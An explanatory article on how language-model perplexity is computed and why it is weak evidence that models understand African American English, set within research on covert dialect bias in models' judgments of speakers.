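# Perplexity as a measure of how well language models understand dialect, and its use in arguments about bias

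## Dialect bias in language models and the two explanations for it

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text; a lower score means a better prediction. Researchers mostly use it to compare models, but since 2024 they have also used it in an argument about racial bias. Language models judge people who write in African American English (AAE) more harshly than people who write the same thing in Standard American English (SAE). One possible reason is that the models understand AAE poorly. The researchers who did most to document the bias rejected that explanation, citing perplexity as evidence. Whether that evidence is good enough depends on how closely predicting a text is related to understanding it.

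A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. (Some models, such as RoBERTa, predict a hidden token instead.) A chatbot writes by choosing a token based on those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model learns the probabilities from a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, so they reflect the habits and opinions of the people who wrote it.

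### African American English

A non-standard dialect is a variety of a language other than the one that schools, publishers and institutions favour. Linguists do not regard such varieties as faulty versions of the standard. According to *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide to AAE from ORAAL at the University of Oregon, all varieties follow systematic rules and none is more "correct" than another. Millions of people in the United States speak AAE. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) notes that not all African Americans speak it and that some of its speakers are not African American.

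Three features of AAE recur in the research. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of an atlas of language structures, accepts "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but rejects the same sentence about a single pool, because one pool's staying in place is not a recurring event. AAE speakers can also leave out the copula, the linking verb "is" or "are", as in "Sue runnin", though they almost always keep the verb in "I'm". The third feature, "finna", marks the immediate future, so "she finna help" means that she is about to help.

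Someone who reads habitual "be" as an incorrect "is", and concludes that Sue is singing right now, has misunderstood the sentence. A language model could misunderstand it in the same way.

### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialect with the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' traits. Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King adapted the technique to language models. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, came out in March 2024, and *Nature* published the final version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, that August.

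Matched guise probing starts with a text in AAE, such as a tweet that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put it into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and record the probability that the model gives "intelligent", "lazy" and other adjectives as the next word. Then they do the same with an SAE text. The prompt never mentions race. Small wording changes can shift a model's probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann and colleagues used nine prompts. Their 37 adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies, begun in 1933, on which traits Americans ascribed to ethnic groups.

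When the AAE and SAE texts form pairs with the same meaning, the association score of an adjective *x* with AAE, for a given prompt, is

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{AAE text } i)}{P(x\mid \text{SAE text } i)}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs and each text sits inside the prompt. A positive score means that the model finds the adjective likelier after AAE. Because the score compares an adjective only with itself, words that are common in general get no head start. (For texts that do not form pairs, the researchers average the probabilities over each set before they take the log ratio.)

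Stereotype strength then sums up a model in one number. It is the mean score of the adjectives that made up the 1933 stereotype of African Americans, minus the mean score of all the other adjectives:

$$\delta = \bar{q}_{\text{stereotypical}} - \bar{q}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one pair of texts and only four adjectives:

| Adjective | In the 1933 stereotype? | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Log ratio |
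|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | yes | 0.0120 | 0.0100 | 0.18 |
| ignorant | yes | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.10 |
| brilliant | no | 0.0045 | 0.0050 | −0.11 |
| kind | no | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.00 |

The stereotypical adjectives average 0.14 and the others −0.05, so the stereotype strength is about 0.19. Undoing the logarithm gives a ratio of about 1.2, which means AAE raised the odds of the stereotypical words relative to the others by about a fifth. Part of that increase comes from "brilliant" becoming less likely. The 1933 stereotype included "musical" and "religious" along with "lazy" and "stupid", so the number measures agreement with an old stereotype, which is close to hostility but not quite the same.

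A single feature of AAE is enough to evoke stereotypes in language models. Hofmann and colleagues gave three families of models pairs of short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", and found an average stereotype strength of 0.111 for habitual "be", 0.070 for "finna" and 0.058 for the absent copula. Leaving the "-s" off a verb ("she sing") scored only 0.013. Sentences with at least three AAE features (0.069) also evoked stronger stereotypes than sentences with one (0.029).

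### What the probing found

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five adjectives most associated with AAE were the same in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy. GPT-4's were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. But when the prompt named Black people, GPT-4's top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant". The researchers call bias triggered by dialect alone "covert" and bias that appears when a prompt names the group "overt".

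With the same method, but occupations in place of adjectives, the models matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs, though for GPT-3.5 the link with prestige was weak and not statistically significant. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most associated with AAE, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. In a mock trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. For GPT-4 alone the figures were 49.8% and 35.3%. The trials isolate the effect of dialect when a model has no other evidence, but they are artificial and none of the tweets came from a court case, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a real system would convict anyone.

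GPT-4 is now an old model, but later work has found similar biases elsewhere. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied a matched guise design to judgements about housing and found covert bias that varied with both racial identity and prestige. Their comparison included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin as well as AAE. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) returned to tweets that Hofmann's team had used and found more bias when a model rated both versions of a tweet together.

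The contrast between polite overt answers and hostile covert ones has held up less well. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used the same probing to study the limits of training on human feedback, found unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in every model it tested. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias in nearly all its models, and the bias was stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when it showed dialect text. Poor comprehension of dialect cannot explain the bias when the prompt gives only the label, because there is no dialect text to misunderstand.

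### The texts behind the evidence

Much of the evidence on AAE comes from tweets. TwitterAAE, the collection that Blodgett and colleagues built, began with 59.2 million tweets from 2013 whose location tags placed them in small US Census areas. A statistical model learned which words were associated with which neighbourhood demographics, and the researchers kept the users whose language closely fitted one group. This left 830,000 tweets aligned with African American demographics and 7.3 million aligned with white ones. Although no one labelled the tweets by hand, habitual "be" was about twelve times as frequent in the first set as in the second, as expected. The first set also contained a good deal of unusual spelling, and 79% of its most typical words were missing from a very large dictionary, compared with 58% for the white set. Any measure based on prediction will therefore reflect spelling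 as well as grammar.

Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, took 2,019 AAE tweets from this collection and paid crowd workers to translate them into SAE. Hofmann's team used the resulting meaning-matched pairs alongside unpaired tweets from TwitterAAE. In a check of 156 pairs, native AAE speakers judged that 90% kept the meaning, while people who switch between the two varieties put it at 95%. In one pair that Hofmann and colleagues print, the AAE writer is "finna go to sleep", meaning about to, but the SAE version has the writer "finally going to sleep". The translator seems to have misunderstood "finna", the sort of word that a model might also get wrong.

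Other researchers generate dialect by rule. In *VALUE* (2022), Ziems, Chen and colleagues wrote rules for 11 features of AAE, had fluent speakers validate them, and used them to convert standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) extended the approach to other dialects of English. A researcher who uses rules knows exactly which features a text contains, which was necessary for counting AAE features per sentence in Hofmann's experiment. However, the text has only the features someone wrote a rule for.

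In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built the ReDial benchmark by hiring 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 programming, mathematics, logic and planning problems in AAE. The speakers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and people who do not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing. Each problem has a known correct answer, so ReDial tests whether a model can use what it has read. When Lin and colleagues added AAE features to the problems artificially, performance fell, but by less than it did on the human rewrites. Rule-generated text may therefore understate how difficult real AAE is for models.

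### Prejudice or poor comprehension

Hofmann and colleagues trace a model's tendency to call the writer of an AAE tweet ignorant to prejudice in the training data. Web text contains stereotypes about AAE speakers, including "mock ebonics", which parodies them, and a model that learns to predict such text also learns to associate AAE with those stereotypes. Developers filter out much of the open racism and train models on human feedback to avoid the rest. But Hofmann and colleagues argue that people are less aware of covert racism, and that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers alike.

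The rival account, the incomprehension explanation, is that the model judges AAE speakers more harshly because it understands their text poorly. If the model processes "they be feelin too real" as a garbled sentence, it may be more likely to describe the writer as "stupid", even if it has learned nothing about AAE speakers as a group. On average, the models that Lin and colleagues tested solved 59.7% of problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. This gap is evidence that models have trouble with the dialect, which makes the explanation plausible, but solving a logic problem is a different task from judging the writer of a text.

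The two explanations call for different fixes. If the problem is comprehension, developers should train on more AAE, or use something like *DADA* (2023), which trains small add-on modules on individual dialect rules. A prejudiced model could remain prejudiced after this training, and might even get better at recognising the speakers it disparages. If the problem is prejudice, developers should filter out the parodies or use feedback that rewards equal treatment, but neither would help an AAE speaker whose maths question the model misreads.

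Both explanations can be true at once. A model trained on little genuine AAE and a fair amount of mockery of it would plausibly misread the dialect and be biased against its speakers. So an experiment may show that poor comprehension does not account for all of the bias without ruling out that it accounts for some.

Hofmann and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion, stating in their supplement that "the prejudice is not caused by missing comprehensibility". They based this on two perplexity comparisons. Larger models predict AAE better than smaller ones but show stronger covert stereotypes. Models also predict randomly garbled SAE worse than AAE, yet the garbled text evokes weaker stereotypes. Neither comparison tested whether a model could correctly interpret AAE text. The preprint describes the larger models as better at "understanding" AAE, while the *Nature* version uses "processing".

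## How perplexity is computed and what changes it

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens in a text. It requires no questions, answer key or human judges, so researchers can easily compute it for thousands of tweets. But the same model can get very different scores on the same text depending on how a researcher calculates it, and some of these choices affect AAE more than SAE.

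### From probabilities to perplexity

The calculation starts with surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the model found a token given the tokens before it:

$$s_t=-\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0, and one with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the *N* tokens in the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

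$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}s_t\qquad\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{H}$$

Multiplying the probabilities together and taking the *N*th root of the product's inverse gives the same result. Programs add logarithms instead because the product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, as the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* explains (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

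Take a four-word sentence, with invented probabilities, and pretend that each word is one token:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| will | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| help | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| them | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The surprisals add up to 7.60 and average 1.90, so the perplexity is about 6.7. This means the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would score 50,000.

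If "finna" replaces "will" and has a probability of 0.001, with the other probabilities unchanged, the new token is 100 times less likely than the old one. The average surprisal rises to 3.05 and the perplexity to about 21, roughly triple its earlier value. The same substitution would raise perplexity by 26% in a text of 20 tokens and by 5% in a text of 100, so one word can greatly change the perplexity of a short text such as a tweet. The calculation would be the same whether or not the model could tell that "finna" means "about to".

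Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so equal differences in cross-entropy become equal ratios of perplexity. An extra 0.69 nats per token doubles the perplexity, whether it started at 10 or at 100. Ratios are therefore the more natural way to compare perplexity on AAE and SAE, though they do not remove any of the problems below.

### Pseudo-perplexity

RoBERTa predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. As *Transparency at the Source* (2023) points out, predictions of this kind do not multiply together into the probability of a sentence, so RoBERTa has no perplexity in the ordinary sense. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, proposed a substitute. The program hides the first token, records the probability that the model gives it with everything else visible, puts it back, hides the second token, and so on to the end. Pseudo-perplexity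 is then

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(x_t\mid x_{\setminus t})\right)$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text with token *t* hidden. Hofmann and colleagues used it for RoBERTa and also for T5, a model that learns by filling in blanks.

Perplexity and pseudo-perplexity look alike but measure different tasks. Salazar and colleagues give the example of the two-word text "San Francisco". GPT-2 has to predict "San" with no preceding text, for a loss of 7.749 nats, and then "Francisco" after "San", for a loss of 0.944. RoBERTa can see "Francisco" when it predicts "San", so its loss on that word is 0.006, and its loss on "Francisco" is 1.000. Averaged over two tokens, these losses give a perplexity of 77 for GPT-2 and a pseudo-perplexity of 1.7 for RoBERTa. Both models gave "Francisco" a probability of just under 40% after "San", so nearly all of the difference comes from RoBERTa's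 easier task of predicting "San" with "Francisco" visible.

Hofmann and colleagues warn that their results are comparable only between models scored with the same measure, so the smaller RoBERTa model's score of 80 on AAE tweets and the smallest GPT-2's score of 460 don't show that RoBERTa predicts AAE better. Salazar and colleagues add a stricter condition, that two pseudo-perplexities are comparable only if the models share a token vocabulary, which RoBERTa and T5 do not. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens reduces this problem.

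Pseudo-perplexity also makes rare words look far more predictable than they are, as Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. BERT, a model of the same type as RoBERTa, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the program hides only "so", BERT can easily predict it from "uven" and "ir". In one set of test sentences, this flaw was large enough that longer sentences tended to get higher probabilities than shorter ones. Kauf and Ivanova's remedy is to hide the later pieces of the word as well. They did not test dialect, but AAE tweets contain many spellings that a tokenizer would break up, so the original method probably understates how badly RoBERTa predicts these tweets.

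### The tokenizer

Perplexity is based on an average per token, and models differ in how they split text into tokens. Suppose two models assign a text the same probability, with a total surprisal of 24 nats. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 8 tokens, the average is 3 nats and the perplexity is about 20. If the second's splits it into 12, the average is 2 nats and the perplexity is about 7.4. The second model's perplexity is lower only because its tokenizer produces more tokens, even though both models predict the text equally well.

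Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes, *B*, which for plain English is about the number of characters:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\sum_t s_t}{B\,\ln 2}$$

(Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits.) If the text in the example is 40 bytes long, both models score 0.87.

The tokenizer can greatly distort perplexity. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compares the perplexity of SAE tweets from the collection by Groenwold's team with that of altered versions of the same tweets. Perplexity was typically 0.38 times the original for tweets in aLtErNaTiNg capitals and 0.05 times the original for tweets translated into Khmer. The likely explanation is that tokenizers split Khmer script and unusual capitalization into many small pieces, most of which are easy to guess from the piece before. The Khmer figure does not mean that the models were twenty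 times better at Khmer than at English.

The effect is much smaller for AAE. A tokenizer may encode "building" as one token and "buildin'" as three, but Yang found that, averaged over seven tokenizers, AAE tweets needed only 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE translations, or about one extra token in a 15-word tweet.

Yang then tested whether the way tokenizers split words explains why models do worse on AAE. The experiment used nine instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and a cleaned-up version of the ReDial reasoning problems. Yang gave each model the problems twice, once with its normal tokens and once with the text split into single characters, and changed nothing else about the model. If the tokenizer's splitting of AAE caused the gap, using single characters should have closed it, because text in both dialects is then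 split the same way.

They did not. The measure of prediction in this experiment was entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees it. Entropy was higher for the AAE version in 93% of pairs with normal tokens and in 93% with characters. The gap in accuracy between SAE and AAE problems grew in five models and shrank in four, which is about what chance would produce. A simple classifier could also still tell from a model's internal state which dialect it had just read. It was right at least 86% of the time with character tokens, compared with 99% or more with normal ones. (The paper's introduction describes the entropy gap as narrowing under character tokens, but the detailed results show no consistent change.)

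This is good evidence that the way words are split when a model processes text is not the main problem. But all nine models had learned English from normal tokens, and may have learned AAE less well because of them. Testing this would require training models on characters from the start. The experiment also measured entropy, which is related to perplexity but not the same. A model that gives the wrong word a high probability has low entropy and high surprisal, so the experiment does not directly show how much of a perplexity gap the tokenizer causes.

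### Missing words

Leaving out a predictable word raises perplexity, even when the sentence as a whole is no less likely. Suppose a model gives "Sue is running" and "Sue running" the same total surprisal, 13 nats. Perplexity is 76 for the first sentence, which has three tokens, and 665 for the second, which has two. Words such as "is" are usually easy to predict, so they lower the average surprisal per token, and a dialect that can omit them loses that advantage.

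A similar effect may explain another of Yang's results. When the Multi-VALUE rules converted texts into five dialects, the Indian and Singaporean English versions took fewer tokens than SAE, while the AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English versions took more. Yet the Indian and Singaporean versions had the highest perplexities, about four and five times that of SAE. More tokens do not necessarily mean a higher perplexity, and dropping enough words can raise perplexity while reducing the number of tokens.

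Bits per byte only partly solves this, because a missing word also lowers the byte count. For meaning-matched pairs, researchers could compare the total surprisal of the two texts, which measures how unlikely each wording of the same message is under the model. The total is also biased, in favour of the shorter version. It would make sense to report both the total and the average, because if AAE is less predictable on both, missing words cannot be the whole reason.

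### What comes before the text

The first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, because the model has little context. Salazar and colleagues found that GPT-2's average surprisal was highest at the first word and fell as the context grew. These early tokens have little effect on the perplexity of a long article, but a tweet may end before surprisal levels off.

Programs differ in whether they count the first token. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide for users of a popular software library, skips it because nothing comes before it. Kauf and Ivanova put a start marker in front of the text when they scored GPT-2, so the first token had a probability too. For "San Francisco", GPT-2's perplexity is 77 if the first token counts and 2.6 if it does not. The effect on a normal tweet would be far smaller, but two studies that treat the first token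 differently could still report quite different perplexities for the same model and tweets.

In long texts, perplexity also depends on how much context the model has for each token. Hugging Face scored GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles, first in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and then in overlapping blocks, which gave nearly every token at least 512 tokens of context. The perplexity fell from 19.44 to 16.44.

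A prompt is also context. In matched guise probing, the words before the tweet ("A person who says") make it more likely that speech will follow. Hofmann and colleagues apparently measured perplexity on the tweets without these prompts. If so, their scores do not quite measure how well the models predicted the tweets within the prompts used to elicit judgments of the writers. Adding other tweets by the same person would probably change the score still more, and might lower perplexity more for AAE than for SAE, since those tweets would indicate the dialect.

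Repetition within the text also lowers perplexity. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, studied text from models that they had pushed towards particular topics. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, which is useless but very easy to predict, while some of the most fluent and original sentences had high perplexities. Overall, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency, as judged by another language model, was zero. People's tweets are seldom that repetitive, so the correlation would presumably be better for them. Perplexity is still a poor guide to the quality of any single text, though Macocco and colleagues think it may be suitable for comparing models.

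### Averaging over many texts

A researcher who scores thousands of tweets has to decide how to combine their perplexities. If two texts of equal length have perplexities of 20 and 2,000, their ordinary mean is 1,010, because the worse text dominates. Their geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms and taking the exponential of the result, is 200. This method is consistent with the definition of perplexity because it treats the two texts as one long text.

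Hofmann and colleagues report a mean and a standard deviation for each model, which implies that they computed a perplexity for each tweet and took the arithmetic mean. For the smallest GPT-2 on AAE, the mean is 460.0 and the standard deviation is 834.4. Because perplexity cannot go below 1, the scores must be heavily skewed, with most tweets well under 460 and a few in the thousands. The SAE scores are also skewed, but less so, with a mean of 140.9 and a standard deviation of 158.8.

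The skew makes the dialect gap look larger. If both sets of scores followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, the geometric means would be about 222 for AAE and 94 for SAE. The AAE mean would then be 2.4 times the SAE mean, compared with 3.3 times for the ordinary means, so the gap would be smaller but would remain. This is a rough estimate, and an exact figure would require the scores of the individual tweets.

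### Training after pre-training

After a model has learned from ordinary text (pre-training), developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The model then assigns more probability to the kind of sentence a helpful assistant would write. Few tweets in either dialect read like that, so the model's perplexity on tweets may rise even if it understands them as well as before.

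Macocco and colleagues had a separate, unaltered model calculate every perplexity, because some of their methods involved further training and they did not know how this would alter a model's own probabilities. Researchers measuring how well a particular model predicts AAE cannot substitute another model, because they need that model's own probabilities. They can compare it with the version from before the further training, if the developer has released one. GPT-3.5 was the only model trained on human feedback in Hofmann and colleagues' perplexity comparison, and its score on SAE was oddly poor for its size.

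Perplexity can also be too low. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model gives artificially high probabilities to test text that was in its training data. The TwitterAAE tweets have been available to researchers for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. A model that has memorised a tweet will predict it almost perfectly, even if it predicts other text in the dialect poorly.

### Closed models

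Computing perplexity requires the model's probability for each token the writer used, even when that probability is low. Companies that sell access to a model through an interface may not provide these probabilities. When Hofmann and colleagues did their study, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only GPT-4's five most likely next tokens. A word like "finna" would often fall outside the top five, so the missing probabilities would tend to be the ones that matter most for AAE.

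The researchers worked around the limit for the adjectives by restricting GPT-4's output to the words on their list, reading off the top five probabilities and assuming the remaining words were equally likely. This is enough to find the adjectives a model most associates with a dialect, but perplexity requires a probability for every token in every tweet, and they left GPT-4 out of that comparison.

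The restriction described there dates from 2024 and may have changed since, but access to models still affects what researchers can measure. In 2026, Yang tested GPT-5.5 on the ReDial problems, which only require checking whether the answer is right. For measurements that required a model's losses or internal states, Yang used smaller models with public weights, which researchers can run and inspect themselves. Most of what is known about perplexity and AAE therefore comes from models that are smaller or older than the ones people now use.

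## Why predicting a text differs from understanding it

Understanding a text means working out what its writer meant and being able to use it. Someone who reads "Sue be singing in church" could take it to mean that Sue often sings there or that she is singing there now. The reader understands the sentence only by arriving at the message the writer intended. To do this, the reader needs $P(m\mid s)$, the probability of each possible message *m* given the string of words *s*. Perplexity depends on $P(s)$, the probability of the words themselves.

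Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(m\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid m)\,P(m)}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(m)$ is how likely the message was before the reader saw the text. The likelihood, $P(s\mid m)$, is how often someone with that message would put it in those words. The denominator, $P(s)$, is the same for every candidate message, so it doesn't affect which message is most probable, and a reader could know it exactly without knowing what the sentence meant.

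The formula describes the problem that any reader has to solve, by whatever means. Language models have no built-in list of messages and their probabilities. Researchers usually check how well a model solves the problem by giving it a task that depends on the meaning.

### A clear sentence and an ambiguous one

Suppose that "Sue be singing in church" has only the two meanings above, and that they are equally likely beforehand. With invented numbers, a writer who means that Sue often sings there chooses these words one time in a million, and a writer who means that she is singing now chooses them one time in a billion. Compare a sentence in SAE, "Visiting relatives can be boring", which could be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. Suppose that writers with either meaning would choose those words one time in a thousand. If each sentence is five tokens long, the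 results are:

| | "Sue be singing in church" | "Visiting relatives can be boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under one meaning | 1 in a million (often sings) | 1 in a thousand (going to see them) |
| Likelihood under the other | 1 in a billion (singing now) | 1 in a thousand (they come to stay) |
| Probability of the words, $P(s)$ | about 1 in 2 million | 1 in a thousand |
| Perplexity | 18 | 4 |
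| Probability of the likelier meaning | 99.9% | 50% |

The AAE sentence is about 2,000 times less probable than the SAE sentence, but its meaning is almost perfectly clear, whereas a reader of the SAE sentence can only guess between two equally likely meanings.

With equal starting odds, the interpretation depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, while perplexity depends on their size. If both likelihoods for the AAE sentence were a thousand times smaller, its perplexity would rise from 18 to about 72, but the reader would still be 99.9% sure of the meaning. Context can change the starting odds. If it made the reader think beforehand that the writer was a thousand times more likely to be describing the present moment, the two meanings of the AAE sentence would end up equally likely.

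The words in an ambiguous sentence can be entirely predictable even when its meaning is not, and models have trouble with such sentences even in ordinary standard language. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences, such as one in which the police find a door that either has no lock or is not locked. Native speakers wrote out the plausible readings. Models tended to commit confidently to one reading when asked to interpret the sentences. Three models from Google's Gemma 2 family produced only 27% to 32% of the listed readings, and a hint that the sentence was ambiguous changed this by less than a percentage point. Newer models may do better.

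### How a text gets its probability

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, asked what a model's probabilities reveal about its knowledge of grammar. They treat each sentence in a body of text as the product of someone with a message who words it either correctly or with an error:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g} P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

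The variable *g* is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. For each message the writer might have intended, the formula multiplies how common the message is, how often people word it correctly (or incorrectly), and how likely they are then to write this exact sentence. The sum of these products is the probability of the sentence.

A language model can give a grammatical sentence a low probability because the sentence's message is unusual. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", although only the first is grammatical. People rarely have reason to write about more than one moon.

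AAE forms are not errors, so the equation needs a change before it can describe dialect. The natural adaptation replaces *g* with *v*, the variety that the writer chooses, which is either AAE or SAE:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{v} P(s\mid m,v)\,P(v\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Both varieties now have correct sentences of their own, and some strings, such as "I'm tired", belong to both. People make typing errors in either variety, but these can count as part of the wording.

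### What the gap between paired texts measures

In a meaning-matched pair, an AAE text *a* and an SAE text *b* express the same message *m*. If neither text has another plausible meaning, and each belongs to only one variety, every other term in the sum is negligible. The difference between their log-probabilities is then

$$\ln\frac{P(b)}{P(a)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{SAE}\mid m)}{P(\text{AAE}\mid m)}+\ln\frac{P(b\mid m,\text{SAE})}{P(a\mid m,\text{AAE})}$$

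The probability of the message has cancelled out, as it does when Hu and colleagues derive the difference between a correct sentence and its incorrect counterpart. The remaining terms measure how often people with this message write it in each variety, and how common this particular wording is within the variety. Both describe what people write, not whether a reader can recover *m* from *a*.

Suppose that 99 out of 100 people who write a certain message write it in SAE and the other writes it in AAE, and that the two wordings are equally typical of their varieties. The AAE text is then 4.6 nats less probable. If both texts are 15-token tweets, the difference is 0.31 nats per token, which makes the perplexity of the AAE tweet 36% higher. A model that had perfectly learned the frequencies in its training text would show this gap however well it understood AAE.

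Most texts have at least a slim chance of meaning something else. Bayes' rule gives a version of the comparison that allows for this:

$$\frac{P(b)}{P(a)}=\frac{P(b\mid m)}{P(a\mid m)}\times\frac{P(m\mid a)}{P(m\mid b)}$$

The final fraction does depend on comprehension, but in an unexpected direction. If the SAE text is perfectly clear and the AAE text gives the reader a 50% chance of finding the right meaning, the fraction is one half and the gap shrinks, because the AAE text gains probability from the other message it could express. So, for a given rate at which writers choose each wording, ambiguity makes the AAE text easier to predict. The effect is small, since a factor of two spread over 15 tokens changes perplexity by only 5%.

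All of this assumes that the two texts have the same meaning. When a translator renders "finna" as "finally", the messages differ, so their probabilities no longer cancel. Another translation in the dataset changes "Why you trippin" to "Why are you overreacting?", which keeps the complaint but changes the tone. Hofmann and colleagues also measured perplexity on unpaired tweets. The message probabilities don't cancel there either, so a perplexity gap partly reflects what people were writing about.

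Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as their meanings became less similar, as would happen if both probabilities depended on a shared message. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. Hu and colleagues then pooled the English sentences and tried five ways of scoring each one without its partner. None scored a randomly chosen grammatical sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time. The average log-probability per token, on which perplexity is based, was among the better scores, so a single text's perplexity is weak evidence even about its grammar.

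### A confident misreading

A reader can also be sure of a meaning and be wrong. In AAE, a stressed "been", which linguists write as BIN, places something in the remote past. Yu and Farinella write in *Variability in the prosodic realization of remote past in African American English* that "Lola BIN married" means that Lola has been married for a long time and still is. A speaker of SAE may take it as "Lola has been married", which suggests that the marriage is over. *Investigation of the Effect of Contextual Factors on BIN Production in AAE* notes that both varieties also use "been" in the ordinary present perfect. The word looks familiar, so an SAE speaker has little reason to suspect a different meaning.

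Explaining the form does not always prevent the mistake. In *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation*, a message to a linguistics mailing list in 2000, a teacher described explaining it to a grammar class and then setting homework with questions from a survey by John Rickford, a linguist who had written about BIN since the 1970s. The students mostly interpreted BIN correctly, but 14 of the 40 answered that "She BEEN married" does not mean that she is still married. All but three of the students were white. The question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have produced about 20 wrong answers, and some of the 14 may have been guessing too. The exercise was informal, but the error rate is striking for students who had just been taught the form.

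Two language models could interpret BIN in opposite ways and still have the same perplexity. Suppose that the two meanings of "She been married" are equally likely beforehand, and that under one model the words are 100 times more likely to come from a writer who means that she is still married than from one who means that she no longer is. The second model has the same two likelihoods in reverse. Each model then assigns 99% probability to its own reading, but both give the sentence the same probability, so perplexity cannot show which model has understood it.

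Written text makes the problem harder because it usually does not show stress. A tweet with "she been" might have BIN or the unstressed "been" that AAE speakers use where SAE has "has been". Hofmann and colleagues tested the unstressed form, with phrases such as "she been pulling", and found a stereotype strength of 0.062, slightly more than for the absent copula. Even in speech, BIN does not always stand out. Yu and Farinella note earlier reports of cases where its pitch rises only slightly, after a much larger rise in the same sentence.

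BIN is also too rare to affect perplexity much. Green, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Range in the Use and Realization of BIN in African American English*, found only 20 examples in the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a collection of recorded speech. If a form makes up one token in a thousand and a model's surprisal at it falls by 3 nats, the average surprisal falls by 0.003 nats and perplexity by 0.3%. A model could therefore learn to recognise BIN without any visible change in its perplexity on a collection of tweets.

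### Accent, effort and intelligibility

Researchers who study foreign accents faced a similar confusion between how unusual speech sounds and how well people understand it. In *Foreign Accent, Comprehensibility, and Intelligibility in the Speech of Second Language Learners* (1995), Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing separated three properties:

- Accentedness is how different the speech sounds from what the listener is used to.
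- Comprehensibility is how easy the listener finds it to understand.
- Intelligibility is how much of it the listener actually understands.

In one study, native English speakers listened to recordings of Mandarin speakers talking in English. They rated each recording for accent and ease of understanding, and wrote down what they heard to test its intelligibility. Even some heavily accented speech was perfectly intelligible.

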